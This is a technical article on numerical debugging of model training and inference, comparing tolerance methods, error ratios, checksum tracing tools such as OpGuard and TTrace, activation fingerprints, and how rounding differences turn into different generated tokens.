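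Timing and scale are harder to reproduce. When Zhou and colleagues replaced OpGuard's recorder with one that forced the GPUs to wait at each step, 4 of the 20 production bugs stopped occurring. In another case, a failure in a run on 1,024 machines did not recur in a test on 512, because the test left out the one faulty machine.

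## What can be compared when the bits are not expected to match?

Many useful comparisons are between programs that never produce identical bits. An engineer may want to check a fast serving engine against a slower, trusted implementation, a quantized model (one that stores numbers in fewer bits) against the original, or one kind of chip against another. The embedding lookup may still match because it only copies numbers, but almost every checksum after it differs, so the engineer learns nothing from the first mismatch. They have to find the first difference that is larger than expected, which requires a measure of difference and an estimate of how large it should be. Ordinary checksums provide neither, so most tools for these comparisons save whole tensors from selected layers.

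### Three measures of difference

For a reference tensor r and a candidate tensor c, each with n numbers, the common measures are:

```
relative L2 error      = ‖c − r‖ / ‖r‖      where ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + xₙ²)
relative maximum error = max |cᵢ − rᵢ| / max |rᵢ|
cosine similarity      = (c₁r₁ + … + cₙrₙ) / (‖c‖ × ‖r‖)
```

The first two follow AWS's *Tensor Compare Design*, which describes a tool for comparing Amazon's Neuron chips with a CPU. Cosine similarity measures whether two tensors point in the same direction, and is 1 when they do.

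Suppose the reference tensor consists of 4,096 ones. Three wrong candidates give these results:

| Candidate | Cosine similarity | Relative L2 error | Relative maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| one number is −1 | 0.9995 | 3.1% | 200% |
| half the numbers are 3.1% too high, half 3.1% too low | 0.9995 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| every number is doubled | 1 | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the products add up to 4,095 − 1 = 4,094 and both tensors have norm 64, so the cosine is 4,094/4,096, which looks nearly perfect even though one number has the wrong sign. Only the maximum error distinguishes this fault from small errors spread over the whole tensor. The third row shows that cosine similarity also does not detect a wrong scale.

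A sample report from Modular's layer-comparison guide shows the same problem. One layer uses the wrong activation function, and its output has a cosine similarity of 0.9994 with the reference, but at least one number is off by 97 percent. In the layer before it, the largest relative difference is about 0.00002 percent. Modular divides each difference by the reference number at the same position, which makes small errors easy to see but can exaggerate harmless ones where the reference number is near zero.

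### Why fixed tolerances fail

Tests of GPU kernels usually accept a result if it satisfies

```
|c − r| ≤ atol + rtol × |r|
```

for every element, where the engineer chooses the absolute tolerance atol and the relative tolerance rtol. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, found that these tolerances can be far too loose. A vLLM test for one type of layer set both to 0.5, so if the correct value was 1, anything from 0 to 2 passed. The kernel had a wrong memory offset that corrupted some outputs. The test missed it, partly because it also checked only one output head and channel. In the histories of 11 kernel libraries, engineers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them.

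Tolerances can also be too strict. PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24 percent of correct runs of Liger-Kernel, a library of training kernels. In one case, the correct gradient was 0.00146491. Liger returned 0.00146484 but failed the test because the bfloat16 PyTorch reference was inaccurate and returned 0.0018158.

No single tolerance works for all inputs because rounding error depends on the size of the terms in a sum, and the sum can be much smaller than its terms. Suppose the terms 1,000 and −999 each have an error of up to 0.1 percent. Their sum is 1, but its error can be almost 2. If the second term were +999, the same error would be only 0.1 percent of the sum.

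*Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) measures the error of correct kernels and sets each tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of that error, separately for each operation and number format. These tolerances caught 82.4 percent of runs with buggy kernels, 9.3 percentage points more than the existing ones, but false alarms rose from none to 20 in 1,882 correct runs.

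Shi's own tool, numoracle, computes a bound for each output number from the actual input. The engineer writes a reference program that specifies where the kernel rounds and in which format, but leaves the order of additions open. For a sum of n products, if u is the largest relative error of one rounding, the error is at most about

```
worst case:                   n × u × (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|)
if errors behave randomly:    λ × √n × u × (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|)
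```

Here λ is a safety factor. Random errors partly cancel, so with 4,096 products the second bound is 64/λ times tighter than the first. In tests on 13 operators, numoracle caught 116 of 124 inserted faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances. It raised no false alarms in the main tests. The second bound is valid only if rounding errors average zero, which fails for inputs such as a tensor of identical values, so numoracle also offers a worst-case mode.

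### TTrace: perturb the reference

Writing out every rounding step of a whole model would be a lot of work. *TTrace* estimates the expected error by experiment instead, using relative L2 error over each tensor. A simple threshold would be machine epsilon, the relative size of one rounding error, which is at most about 0.4 percent in bfloat16. But errors build up from layer to layer, and models use different formats in different places. TTrace therefore runs the reference program twice:

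```
run 1:  input X         →  tensors Y₁, Y₂, …
run 2:  input X + ΔX    →  tensors Y₁′, Y₂′, …
        (ΔX is random and about as large as machine epsilon)

expected error at tensor l  =  ‖Yₗ′ − Yₗ‖ / ‖Yₗ‖
```

Both runs use the same program, so any difference between them comes from the small change to the input. This difference grows through the model roughly as rounding differences would in a correct candidate. TTrace uses this growth to set a threshold for each tensor and reports any candidate tensor whose difference from the reference exceeds its threshold.

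The method assumes that layers don't amplify small changes much. If each layer multiplies the incoming error by C and adds about one machine epsilon (ε) of its own, the error after L layers is

```
ε × (1 + C + C² + … + C^(L−1))
```

With 128 layers, this is 128ε for C = 1 and about 257ε for C = 1.01. For C = 1.1 it is about 2 million ε, and rounding error that large would hide almost any bug. *TTrace* proves that C is very likely close to 1 in a transformer with newly initialized weights. The proof doesn't cover the trained weights used in inference, so an engineer would have to rely on the measured growth there.

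All the published results are from training. TTrace detected 11 known bugs in two NVIDIA libraries, Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, and found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. One of the known bugs selected the wrong word embeddings when the embedding table was split across GPUs. The loss took more than 4,000 training steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3 percent from that of a correct run. TTrace found the bug in one step, which took 54 seconds.

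In the two bugs that *TTrace* plots, the errors were around 100ε, while rounding errors were around ε. The embedding error was largest in the first few layers, and later layers absorbed it, so comparing only the last layers could have missed it. *TTrace* finds the faulty module with the input overwriting described earlier.

### Dividing by the reference's own error

The expected error can also come from running the reference in two number formats, once in 16 bits and once in FP32. AWS calls this a three-way comparison. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, use the same idea to find bugs in serving engines:

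```
        ‖candidate − FP32 reference‖
R  =  ――――――――――――――――――――――――――――――――
      ‖16-bit reference − FP32 reference‖
```

A correct 16-bit candidate should be about as far from the FP32 result as the 16-bit reference is, so R should be close to 1. Both tools use 1.5 as the default limit. If the 16-bit reference is off by 0.40 and the candidate by 0.42, R is 1.05. If a bug makes the candidate off by 5, R is 12.5.

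This helps most deep in the model, where even correct runs can differ a lot. In AWS's sample output, the final logits have a relative maximum error of 38 percent when compared directly with FP32, far above the 1 percent limit. In the sample three-way report, the logits' error ratio is only 1.14. If both reports describe the same run, the CPU's bfloat16 logits were almost as far off as the chip's.

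The lower-precision reference for a quantized model has to use the same quantization, because otherwise a high ratio may only reflect the intended loss of precision from quantization. Gu and colleagues tested this with correct models in FP8, an 8-bit format, using vLLM as the reference for SGLang. At least 99 percent of the ratios for each of three models were 1.31 or lower.

AWS also compares the distributions of errors. It sorts each run's errors into a histogram and adds up √(pᵢqᵢ) over the bins, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two runs' shares of errors in bin i. This sum, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is 1 for identical histograms. A few large errors have little effect on it, which AWS presents as an advantage, but this also makes it poor at detecting a single badly wrong value.

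The tensors have to be aligned before any of these comparisons. In AWS's setup, the reference recomputes the whole sequence for each new token, while the Neuron run produces only the new token's row. The tool matches steps by token position, keeps only the reference's last row, and removes padding, for example by trimming 2,304 numbers back to 2,048. On one chip generation, a model's numbers are also in a shuffled order, which the engineer has to undo.

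Huawei's *Network-Wide Profiling and Comparison* starts from a single token, as the msprobe guide does, and explains how to find the first of that token's tensors that fails the accuracy requirement. In the example, a linear operation produces that tensor, and the engineer then tests the operation on its own.

### Ekka: agents that match the layers

Gu and colleagues automated this process in a system called Ekka. One bug in their benchmark made vLLM apply sliding-window attention, which is limited to recent tokens, to every layer of Gemma 3 instead of only some. Accuracy on one test fell by nearly 30 percent with no error message, and developers spent months looking for the cause in the wrong places.

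Ekka uses language-model agents, which are models that can call tools and work in several steps. First, an agent matches the components of the two programs. It can't rely on names alone, because components with the same name can do different things. Both vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers have a component called `RotaryEmbedding`, but one applies a rotation to the activations and the other only computes the sines and cosines for that rotation. The agent can look up each component's code, and a separate check requires the agent to match every component or explain why it has no counterpart.

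Next, an agent writes Python code to make the matched tensors comparable. For example, it may join three separate query, key and value tensors to match one combined tensor in vLLM. Ekka then computes R for each component in order. An agent looks for the earliest point where R rises and stays high, and names three suspects.

The benchmark has 17 real bugs from vLLM and SGLang. Ekka's three suspects included the faulty component in 80 percent of single runs. With five runs per bug, it found 15 of the 17 bugs (88 percent) at least once. On a subset of nine bugs, its single-run success rate was 84 percent, compared with 60 and 48 percent for two general coding agents using the same language model. A diagnosis cost about $30.

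The error ratio separated correct and faulty components well. For every model, the 99th percentile of the ratio among correct components was at most 1.41, while the faulty components in the nine-bug subset had ratios from 3.13 to 1,093.75. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2.5 barely changed the results. Lining up the tensors mattered much more. Without the helper tools and stored examples for that step, single-run accuracy fell from 84 to 39 percent, even though the agent received the correct component matches.

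The 80 percent figure applies to bugs that are relatively easy to reproduce. Gu and colleagues excluded candidates that needed unavailable hardware, very large models, unsupported features, old software or unusual timing. They also say that Ekka is less suitable for concurrency bugs and corrupted hardware, which may not produce the same divergence twice. Separately, they report four newly diagnosed bugs that developers confirmed, although one of them is also among the 17 in the reproduced benchmark.

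Ekka treats brief spikes in R as likely alignment mistakes. That is sensible when an agent wrote the alignment code, but real errors can also fade, as the embedding bug in *TTrace* did. If a real error faded within a few components, Ekka might classify it as an alignment mistake.

### Activation-DiFR: a fingerprint that keeps distance

Saving whole tensors is impractical if the two runs are on different companies' machines. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a short fingerprint for checking whether a provider runs the model it advertises. Their method, Activation-DiFR, multiplies a token's activation vector a, which has D numbers, by a random matrix P with only k rows. The rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The provider sends the k results, and a verifier runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and applies the same matrix to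 its own vector â:

```
f = P a        f̂ = P â        distance = ‖f − f̂‖ = ‖P(a − â)‖
```

The last step works because matrix multiplication preserves subtraction, so the fingerprint distance depends only on the difference between the activations. On average, the squared fingerprint distance is k/D times the squared full distance, so larger differences usually give larger fingerprint distances. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections approximately preserve distances if k is large enough.

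A tiny example has D = 4 and k = 1, with the single row ½(1, 1, −1, 1):

| Activations | Fingerprint | Distance from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1, 3) | 4 | 0 |
| (4.02, 2, 1, 3) | 4.01 | 0.01 |
| (4, 2, 1, 7) | 6 | 2 |
| (5, 1, 1, 3) | 4 | 0 |

The distance is small for the small change and large for the large one, whereas a good hash would change completely in both cases. The last row shows that a single projection misses changes that cancel out. Using more projections makes this less likely, as does averaging over several tokens.

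Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the method could detect quantization in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Correct runs came from several GPU setups, so the detector had to allow for ordinary numerical differences. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a random faulty sample scores higher than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. The strict score covers only detection thresholds with false-alarm rates below 1 percent.

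| Tokens | 4-bit weights: AUC | 4-bit weights: strict | 8-bit KV cache: AUC | 8-bit KV cache: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9911 | 0.6658 | 0.9206 | 0.5115 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.9854 | 0.9507 | 0.5706 |
| 4 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9836 | 0.6999 |
| 16 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9984 |

Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an ordinary AUC above 0.999, but reaching that level on the strict score took four. The strict score is the better guide because a wrong random seed, which doesn't affect the activations for a given text, still had an ordinary AUC of about 0.85 but a strict score of about 0.51. The ordinary AUC was probably high because all the faulty runs used one GPU setup, so a detector could partly learn to recognize the hardware.

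A provider could also generate text with a cheaper model and then compute the correct fingerprints by running that text through the advertised model. This would remove most of the savings from cheating, but it means the fingerprints don't prove how the text was produced.

Karvonen and colleagues used the method to detect wrong setups, not to find the first faulty operation, but a recorder could in principle store such fingerprints throughout a model. Storing 8 bytes per token would reduce the 82-megabyte tensor from the 10,000-token prompt to 80 kilobytes, and the nearly 30 gigabytes from the full pass to about 29 megabytes.

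### The dispute over tolerances

Zhou and colleagues, who built OpGuard, argue against using tolerances for debugging. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a logit, but in a normalization constant it may indicate a serious bug. If engineers loosen the tolerance to avoid false alarms, they may also hide small but systematic faults, such as a few missing rows in a gradient.

Relative L2 error over a large tensor can hide a single wrong number beneath ordinary rounding error. A tensor with 10,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token has about 41 million numbers. If they are all of similar size and one has the wrong sign, the error is 2/√41,000,000, or about 0.03 percent. Rounding every number to bfloat16 once gives a larger error, about 0.15 percent. TTrace, which uses one error value per tensor, flagged only 11 of OpGuard's 20 production faults. Computing the error separately for each token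 recovers much of the lost sensitivity, since the same wrong sign gives an error of 3.1 percent within that token's 4,096 numbers.

Zhou and colleagues also tested tolerances in OpGuard. With a tolerance of 0.00001 and no controls on nondeterminism, it located 10 of the 20 faults exactly. Raising the tolerance to 0.001 reduced that to 7. The drop from 20 to 10 isn't clear evidence against tolerances, because they also removed the controls on nondeterminism. The further drop to 7 is better evidence, because only the tolerance changed.

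The main argument for tolerances is that two runs often can't match exactly. Karvonen and colleagues point out that real services use different engines, custom kernels and several types of GPU. Zhou and colleagues partly agree, since they treat runs with different reduction orders as different configurations that engineers should not compare. They did match runs from different training frameworks bit for bit, but this required control over the settings of both programs, which a customer checking an outside provider doesn't have.

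Someone still has to decide which differences a tolerance should accept. In another test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues measured how far, in logits, the provider's token scored below the one the verifier would have chosen with the same random numbers. The average was 0.05 for the 4-bit model but 0.06 for a supposedly correct run in Hugging Face Transformers. They excluded that run from their main set of correct runs. Had they included it, a tolerance wide enough for every "correct" implementation could also have accepted 4-bit weights.

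Exact comparison is the better choice within one engine, where an engineer can copy all the settings. Between engines, the engineer can use an error ratio to find a suspicious module, then give both versions of that module identical inputs, which allows a much tighter tolerance.

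## How well does the method find real faults, and what does it cost?

The fullest test of exact comparison so far is the evaluation of OpGuard that Zhou and colleagues presented in July 2026 at OSDI, a computer systems conference. It took place at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company where several of them work, and focused on training. The only inference in ByteDance's workloads was the part of reinforcement learning where the model generates answers to learn from. A smaller set of bugs from public code includes three from ordinary inference.

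When a run goes wrong, ByteDance's engineers first switch settings, swap kernels or test parts of the model separately. If that fails, they choose a reference run, replay both runs from a shared checkpoint with OpGuard recording, and inspect the first divergence. Zhou and colleagues included all 20 failures that had reached this stage. In nine, the reference was a repeat of the same program. In 13, the first mismatch appeared at step 1, so a very short replay was enough.

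### Days by hand, minutes with a trace

For 11 of the failures, the engineering logs were good enough to compare diagnosis times:

| Fault | By hand | With OpGuard |
|---|---|---|
| race in an embedding kernel | 5 days | 15 minutes |
| normalization reads its input too early | 5 days | 5 minutes |
| switch for deterministic attention is off | 3 days | 5 minutes |
| machines combine partial sums in different orders | 3 days | 10 minutes |
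| chip flips a bit in expert routing | 14 days | 30 minutes |
| two programs use different bin counts in expert routing | 4 hours | 5 minutes |
| race in a custom embedding kernel | 8 days | 5 minutes |
| activations return from CPU memory at the wrong time | 2 days | 20 minutes |
| attention kernel lacks a wait between threads | 4 days | 10 minutes |
| fused kernel assumes the wrong memory layout | 5 days | 5 minutes |
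| restart overwrites the optimizer's step count | 3 days | 5 minutes |

The median diagnosis time is four days by hand and five minutes with OpGuard, but the two columns measure different things. The time by hand runs from the opening of a ticket until engineers knew the cause and proposed a fix, including any wait for reruns. The OpGuard times are engineers' rough estimates of how long they needed to open the viewer, inspect the first divergence and confirm it, excluding the replays. The engineers had also already ruled out simpler explanations, and easy bugs never reached OpGuard, so it probably saves much less time on an ordinary bug. For these hard bugs, most of the gap would remain even if the replays took several hours.

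### A race that appeared one step late

The embedding race in the first row is the fault that changed the loss by only about 0.00001. A model for images and text had trained for about 3,000 steps on more than a thousand GPUs when an alert reported an abnormal gradient norm, the overall size of the gradients used to update the weights. Engineers spent five days repeating runs, switching settings and swapping kernels without progress. They searched the forward pass, where the symptom appeared, but it moved to different steps and layers when they reran the job.

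The error actually began in the backward pass before it:

1. A kernel computed how to change the rows of the embedding table. For certain rare patterns of tokens, its threads interfered with each other and a few numbers came out wrong on one GPU.
2. The optimizer used these numbers to update the table.
3. In the next forward pass, the embedding lookup read the corrupted rows.
4. The error spread to other GPUs and later layers.

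An early version of OpGuard did not record the kernels that PyTorch launches automatically in the backward pass, so it reported the lookup in step 3. The lookup had worked correctly but was the first recorded operation to use the corrupted table, so an engineer who followed the report would have searched the wrong kernel. The engineers instead added one line of code that acted on the table's gradient, and the runs became identical. One more test identified the faulty kernel, whose bug had been in PyTorch for seven years. OpGuard now records backward kernels too and would report this one directly.

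Zhou and colleagues say that in every case they evaluated, the reported operation was either inside the faulty kernel or the first to use that kernel's output. An engineer should therefore check what wrote the operation's inputs before concluding that the operation itself is faulty. The KV cache could cause the same problem at inference. If an unrecorded kernel stores a wrong key, the first mismatch appears when attention reads that key, possibly several tokens later.

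### One flipped bit, 30 operations later

The slowest diagnosis in the table involved a mixture-of-experts model that occasionally crashed on one group of machines. The backward pass raised an error about tensors with incompatible numbers of rows.

OpGuard found the first mismatch much earlier, in the forward pass of step 4,232. The operation, `torch.scatter_`, was filling in a table of true and false values that decides which experts receive each token. A faulty chip had flipped one bit, which sent one token to the wrong group of experts. Each token takes up a row, so a misplaced token can leave one tensor with an extra row and another missing one. A tensor with the wrong shape appeared about 30 operations later, where the model combines the experts' outputs.

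A flipped bit in a routing table doesn't obviously explain a crash in the backward pass. The engineers followed the trace from the first mismatch to the wrong shape, which ruled out a race or a badly configured parallel layout. They spent most of the 30 minutes checking this path and stress-testing the operation to confirm a hardware fault. Later mismatches are usually inherited from the first, but here they linked the flipped bit to the crash, so a recorder that stopped at the first mismatch would have been less useful.

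### Faulty chips that pass their tests

OpGuard also has a mode that runs alongside long training jobs and computes checksums only where GPUs exchange data. This mode and later replays found 21 machines that silently corrupted data. All 21 had passed the manufacturers' health checks before the job started, and further tests confirmed that each was faulty. Nobody knows how many faulty machines passed both the health checks and OpGuard.

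*SDCs in the Wild* (2026), another ByteDance paper with some of the same authors, helps explain why the health checks missed them. Chips that pass a general stress test often fail on particular training data. ByteDance's tool SDCHunter therefore replays the exact job and data that triggered a failure. It has handled 40 incidents. Some of these incidents may be the same as OpGuard's.

Engineers can also look for a faulty chip without a second run. In *SCOUT* (2026), GPUs that should hold the same tensor each compute a 64-bit hash of its data type, shape and bytes, then exchange the hashes and compare them to find any that differ. The hash depends on position, so unlike OpGuard's XOR it can detect swapped rows. But if every GPU runs the same wrong code, the hashes all match and the method misses the error.

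### Bugs in public code

Zhou and colleagues also tried OpGuard on ten reported bugs from Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed, GPT-NeoX and Hugging Face Transformers. It located eight, including four long-standing open issues where earlier discussions had settled on a wrong or incomplete explanation.

Three of the eight affected inference:

| Symptom | Cause | Reference run |
|---|---|---|
| outputs vary for a context of one token | kernel uses leftover cached state | same input again |
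| outputs vary with a custom inference kernel | kernel reads its working memory at the wrong offset | custom kernel switched off |
| Qwen2-VL gives different logits when called in two ways | program does not reset stored position data | the other way of calling it |

Three bugs are too few for a success rate, but they are direct evidence that checksum comparison can find inference faults.

The two faults that OpGuard could not locate came before the part of the program it could compare. In one case, a new library version prepared the position numbers incorrectly, so the first model operation already had wrong inputs. In the other, DeepSpeed took an extra optimizer step during setup, and OpGuard reported only a different loss. Checksums of the weights and prepared inputs, taken before the first operation, would help an engineer recognize both faults.

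### Which parts of OpGuard matter

To see what each part of the design contributes, Zhou and colleagues changed one part at a time (two for the tolerance tests) and repeated the 20 production cases:

| Changed version | Exact locations out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 40 hand-placed recording points | 2 |
| tolerance of 0.00001, no controls on nondeterminism | 10 |
| tolerance of 0.001, no controls on nondeterminism | 7 |
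| sum instead of XOR | 14 |
| recorder that makes the GPUs wait | 16 |

A location counts as exact if it matches the one the complete version of OpGuard found. The complete version therefore scores 20 by definition, so the table can't show whether its answers were right. The evidence that they were right is that the engineers confirmed the causes separately.

Coverage made the largest difference. With only 40 recording points, many reports were off by tens of operations. Sums did better than their weaknesses might suggest and were enough in 14 cases. They tended to fail when a fault changed one bit or one token, and the method then reported a location after the actual divergence.

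Four earlier research tools did worse on these cases. Three were designed to find mistakes in a model's architecture or settings on a single device, and they detected only two of the 20 faults. TTrace detected 11, but its reports covered an average of about 7 modules and 46 kernels, which leaves an engineer with a lot of code to search. It missed very small corruptions and intermittent races.

This was a difficult test for TTrace, because only 4 of the 20 cases had the single-device reference it is designed to use. For the rest, Zhou and colleagues supplied references that ran on several devices. On its developers' collection, TTrace found all 11 known bugs, many of them missing or incorrect communication between GPUs. Such bugs can change whole tensors, while several of the ByteDance bugs changed only a few numbers. Both tools did best on the faults their developers had collected, so neither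 score is a good estimate of how well the tool would do on a new set of bugs.

### When recording changes the run

The recorder that made the GPUs wait didn't report the wrong operation in the four cases it lost. The bugs simply stopped happening.

GPU work goes into queues called streams, which can run at the same time. Suppose one stream writes a tensor and another reads it without waiting for the write to finish. The result depends on which operation happens first. If a recorder pauses the program after every operation, the write always finishes before the read starts, and both runs give the correct result. The traces then match even though the program still has the bug.

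OpGuard reduces this disturbance by running each checksum in the same stream as the operation it checks. It keeps thousands of records in memory before a background thread writes them to disk. It still slows the run, so it could hide a race that depends on very precise timing. Saving whole tensors disturbs the timing more, and Zhou and colleagues found that TTrace made some races harder to reproduce.

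PyTorch's DebugMode is closer to the recorder that lost four bugs, because it also makes the program wait. An engineer who suspects a race condition during inference can check for this by repeating the same request several times with DebugMode on and several times with it off. If the answers vary only when it is off, DebugMode has probably hidden the fault.

### Running time

Zhou and colleagues measured OpGuard on jobs with 8 to 512 processors. The last column applies their figures to a replay that normally takes one hour.

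| Recording method | Running time compared with normal | One-hour replay |
|---|---|---|
| checks only where GPUs exchange data | 1.00 to 1.01 times | about 1 hour |
| default mode | about 1.25 to 1.45 times | 75 to 87 minutes |
| full mode | about 1.8 to 1.95 times | 108 to 117 minutes |
| recorder that makes the GPUs wait | about 3.75 times | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| saving every tensor | about 3,000 times | 125 days |

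The slowdown barely grew with the number of processors. In full mode, it rose from 1.78 times on 8 processors to 1.86 times on 512. But the total overhead still grows with the size of the job, because the engineer needs a recording of both runs.

The default mode has less overhead because it skips operations that engineers trust, including matrix multiplications and basic element-by-element arithmetic. If one of these is faulty, the first mismatch appears at the next recorded operation, as it did with the embedding table. Engineers use full mode for bugs that are hard to locate.

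Reinforcement learning had the highest overhead, at 1.44 times in the default mode and 1.94 times in full mode. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to its inference work, where the checksum kernels take up a larger share of the time. Generating one token at a time uses small tensors, so the fixed time needed to launch an extra kernel matters more. An inference server could therefore slow down more than these training jobs, but Zhou and colleagues did not test one.

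*From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* suggests a way to reduce the tracing needed at inference. The engineer first computes a fingerprint of everything the model carries from one token to the next, including the KV cache, then traces individual operations only between the last matching fingerprint and the first mismatch. If the runs first differ at token 500, the first 499 tokens don't need a detailed trace.

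### False alarms

OpGuard gave no false alarms in the 20 production cases once engineers had adapted it to each program. While adapting it, they typically found 2 to 10 harmless differences per new model or type of hardware, such as differences in unused padding or temporary memory. Each took 2 to 3 minutes to confirm and one line of code to filter out. A new program could therefore need up to half an hour of this work before OpGuard can diagnose faults in five minutes.

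Engineers usually treat a mismatch as harmless if the operations around it match. This is less safe at inference, because a wrong value in the KV cache could look just as isolated if no operation reads it until the next token.

The count of zero false alarms also depends on what qualifies as a fault. Two of the 20 cases involved neither a wrong formula nor a broken chip. In one, the machines combined partial sums in different orders, and in the other, two versions of an optimizer accumulated numbers differently. The training loss drifted in both cases, so the engineers had good reason to investigate, but someone looking only for errors could call these reports false alarms.

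### Independent and inference-only tests

Other groups can't easily repeat the ByteDance evaluation. Zhou and colleagues say on the project's repository page that the source code and internal tools are not public. The ten open-source bugs are public, so another team could at least try its own recorder on those.

The results may also not apply to the most common inference bugs. Gu and colleagues studied 70 resolved bugs in vLLM and SGLang and found that about a quarter came from mistakes in how the program defined or configured the model. Comparing the program with itself, as in nine of ByteDance's cases, would usually miss such a mistake. In about half of the 70 cases, developers compared the engine with another framework. That kind of comparison usually requires error ratios like Ekka's instead of exact comparison.

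*The Integer Alibi* (Chen, 2026) independently tests exact comparison at inference. Chen ran models with 8-bit integer weights and activations in vLLM and changed only the matrix multiplication kernel. With Qwen3-1.7B, each kernel gave identical results after a restart, but all 64 answers differed in the largest comparison between the two kernels.

Both kernels add integer products, multiply the sum by two scaling factors and round the result to bfloat16. The integer sum is exact in any order, as long as it fits in 32 bits, which Chen verified. The difference must therefore arise in the scaling or rounding. A decimal example that keeps two significant digits shows how this can happen:

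```
(7 × 0.17) × 0.33  →  1.2 × 0.33   →  0.40
7 × (0.17 × 0.33)  →  7 × 0.056    →  0.39
```

Chen gave both kernels identical inputs at each of the 448 linear layers in two models. The outputs never differed by more than one bfloat16 step. Chen then rounded the weights' scaling factors to powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two normally changes only a number's exponent, so it adds no rounding error. After this change, the outputs of all 448 layers matched in every bit, as did all the complete answers in tests of 8 and 16 prompts.

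Removing the suspected rounding difference also removed the divergence, which is strong evidence that the rounding difference caused it. But Chen introduced the difference deliberately and compared the layers' outputs directly, without a checksum trace. The experiment therefore shows how precisely exact comparison can isolate a known change at inference, but it doesn't measure how often a trace would find an unknown fault.

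## How does a first numerical difference turn into a different answer?

When given the same input, Chen's two matrix multiplication kernels produced outputs that never differed by more than one bfloat16 step at any layer, yet in the largest comparison all 64 answers differed. A model writes text by choosing one token at a time, so a rounding difference changes the text only if it changes which token is chosen.

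An engineer can look for three onsets of divergence between two runs. The tensor onset is the first divergence that a checksum trace finds. The choice onset is the first point where the runs select different experts, next tokens or other discrete options. The text onset is the first word that differs in the visible output. In a model without experts, the choice onset and the text onset usually fall on the same token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router can select a different expert many tokens before the text changes.

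In Verma's batching experiment, the answer from a batch of eight first differed from the solo answer at token 58, while batches of 32 and 128 copies of the prompt matched the solo answer. Verma recorded only where the text first differed. The logits at token 58 would have shown whether two tokens were nearly tied there, and a checksum trace could have shown how much earlier the tensors differed.

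The same gap affects Verma's mixture-of-experts results. Across the batch settings, gpt-oss-20b gave three or four distinct answers and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two, while Qwen3-8B gave one. Tokens routed to different experts could explain the extra answers, but Verma did not log which experts ran, and Qwen3-14B, which has no experts, also gave two answers.

### When a small error changes the chosen token

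Suppose token A leads token B in the reference run, with logits between 16 and 32, so that one bfloat16 step is 0.125.

| Reference logits (A, B) | Change to A | Change to B | Candidate logits (A, B) | Chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.125, 20 | −0.125 | +0.125 | 20, 20.125 | **B** |
| 20.125, 20 | −0.125 | 0 | 20, 20 | depends on the tie rule |
| 20.125, 20 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 20.625, 20.5 | A |
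| 23, 20 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 22.5, 20.5 | A |

In the third row, each logit changes four times as much as in the first, but both move in the same direction, so A stays ahead. In the fourth row, A's lead of 3 absorbs the error. Du and colleagues state the exact condition, which follows from simple algebra. B overtakes A when

```
(change to B) − (change to A)  >  (A's logit − B's logit in the reference run)
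```

One experiment compared bfloat16 and FP16 runs of TinyLlama, a small model, on 100 math problems. Near the end of the model, the size of the difference between the two runs' activations was 1.02 for problems where the texts diverged and 1.14 where they agreed. The top token's lead was 0.039 where the texts diverged and 5.733 where they agreed. The size of the error was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the text would change, while the lead helped a lot.

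In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) found the same pattern with Qwen3-0.6B in bfloat16. They generated text one token at a time, then repeated the generation with padding, with batches of four, and with several guessed tokens checked in one pass. The text diverged 296 times across the three variations. At the first different token, the top token's lead in the reference run was never above 0.375, and it was exactly zero in 39 percent of cases. The median lead over all positions was 3.12, so errors of this size would not change most tokens.

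Near ties may not explain every case. *MarginGate* (2026) compared runs at different batch sizes. In the Llama and Qwen instruct models, one run's token was always among the other run's top three. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, about 10 percent of the differing tokens ranked below the top 50. A small rounding error could cause that only if dozens of tokens had almost the same logit, so an engineer should look for a larger error in those cases.

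### From an expert sum to a different word

A router scores all the experts and keeps the highest few, much as greedy decoding keeps the single highest-scoring token. When experts nearly tie at the cutoff, a small numerical difference can send a token to a different expert. In *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, Tianyang Zhu followed this process in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running the model on a CPU with greedy decoding.

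The model sends each token to six experts and adds up their weighted outputs. The unmodified program rounds each output to bfloat16 and keeps the running sum in FP32. Zhu tried four ways of computing the sum, each with 64 random orderings of the additions for each of three prompts. Each run generated eight tokens. The last two columns show how many of the 192 runs for each method differed from the unmodified program.

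| Scheme | Expert outputs | Running sum | Different experts | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | bfloat16 | FP32 | 0 | 0 |
| P32 | FP32 | FP32 | 192 | 161 |
| A | FP32 | bfloat16 | 192 | 178 |
| B | bfloat16 | bfloat16 | 192 | 172 |

Scheme C uses the program's own number formats, and changing the order had no effect, likely because FP32 has enough digits to add six bfloat16 numbers exactly unless their sizes differ by a factor of thousands. P32 is more precise than the original but still changed most of the texts, so extra precision doesn't make two programs compatible. In 65 of the 576 runs with different experts, all eight tokens stayed the same.

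One run with scheme B shows the three onsets in order. The prompt was "why the sheep", and the first three rows come from the pass over the prompt.

| Point in the run | Unmodified program | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| layer 2, sum of expert outputs | reference values | differ by up to 0.038 |
| layer 3, router | includes expert 225 | includes expert 143 instead |
| logits for the first new token | top token leads by 0.383 | same token leads by 0.447 |
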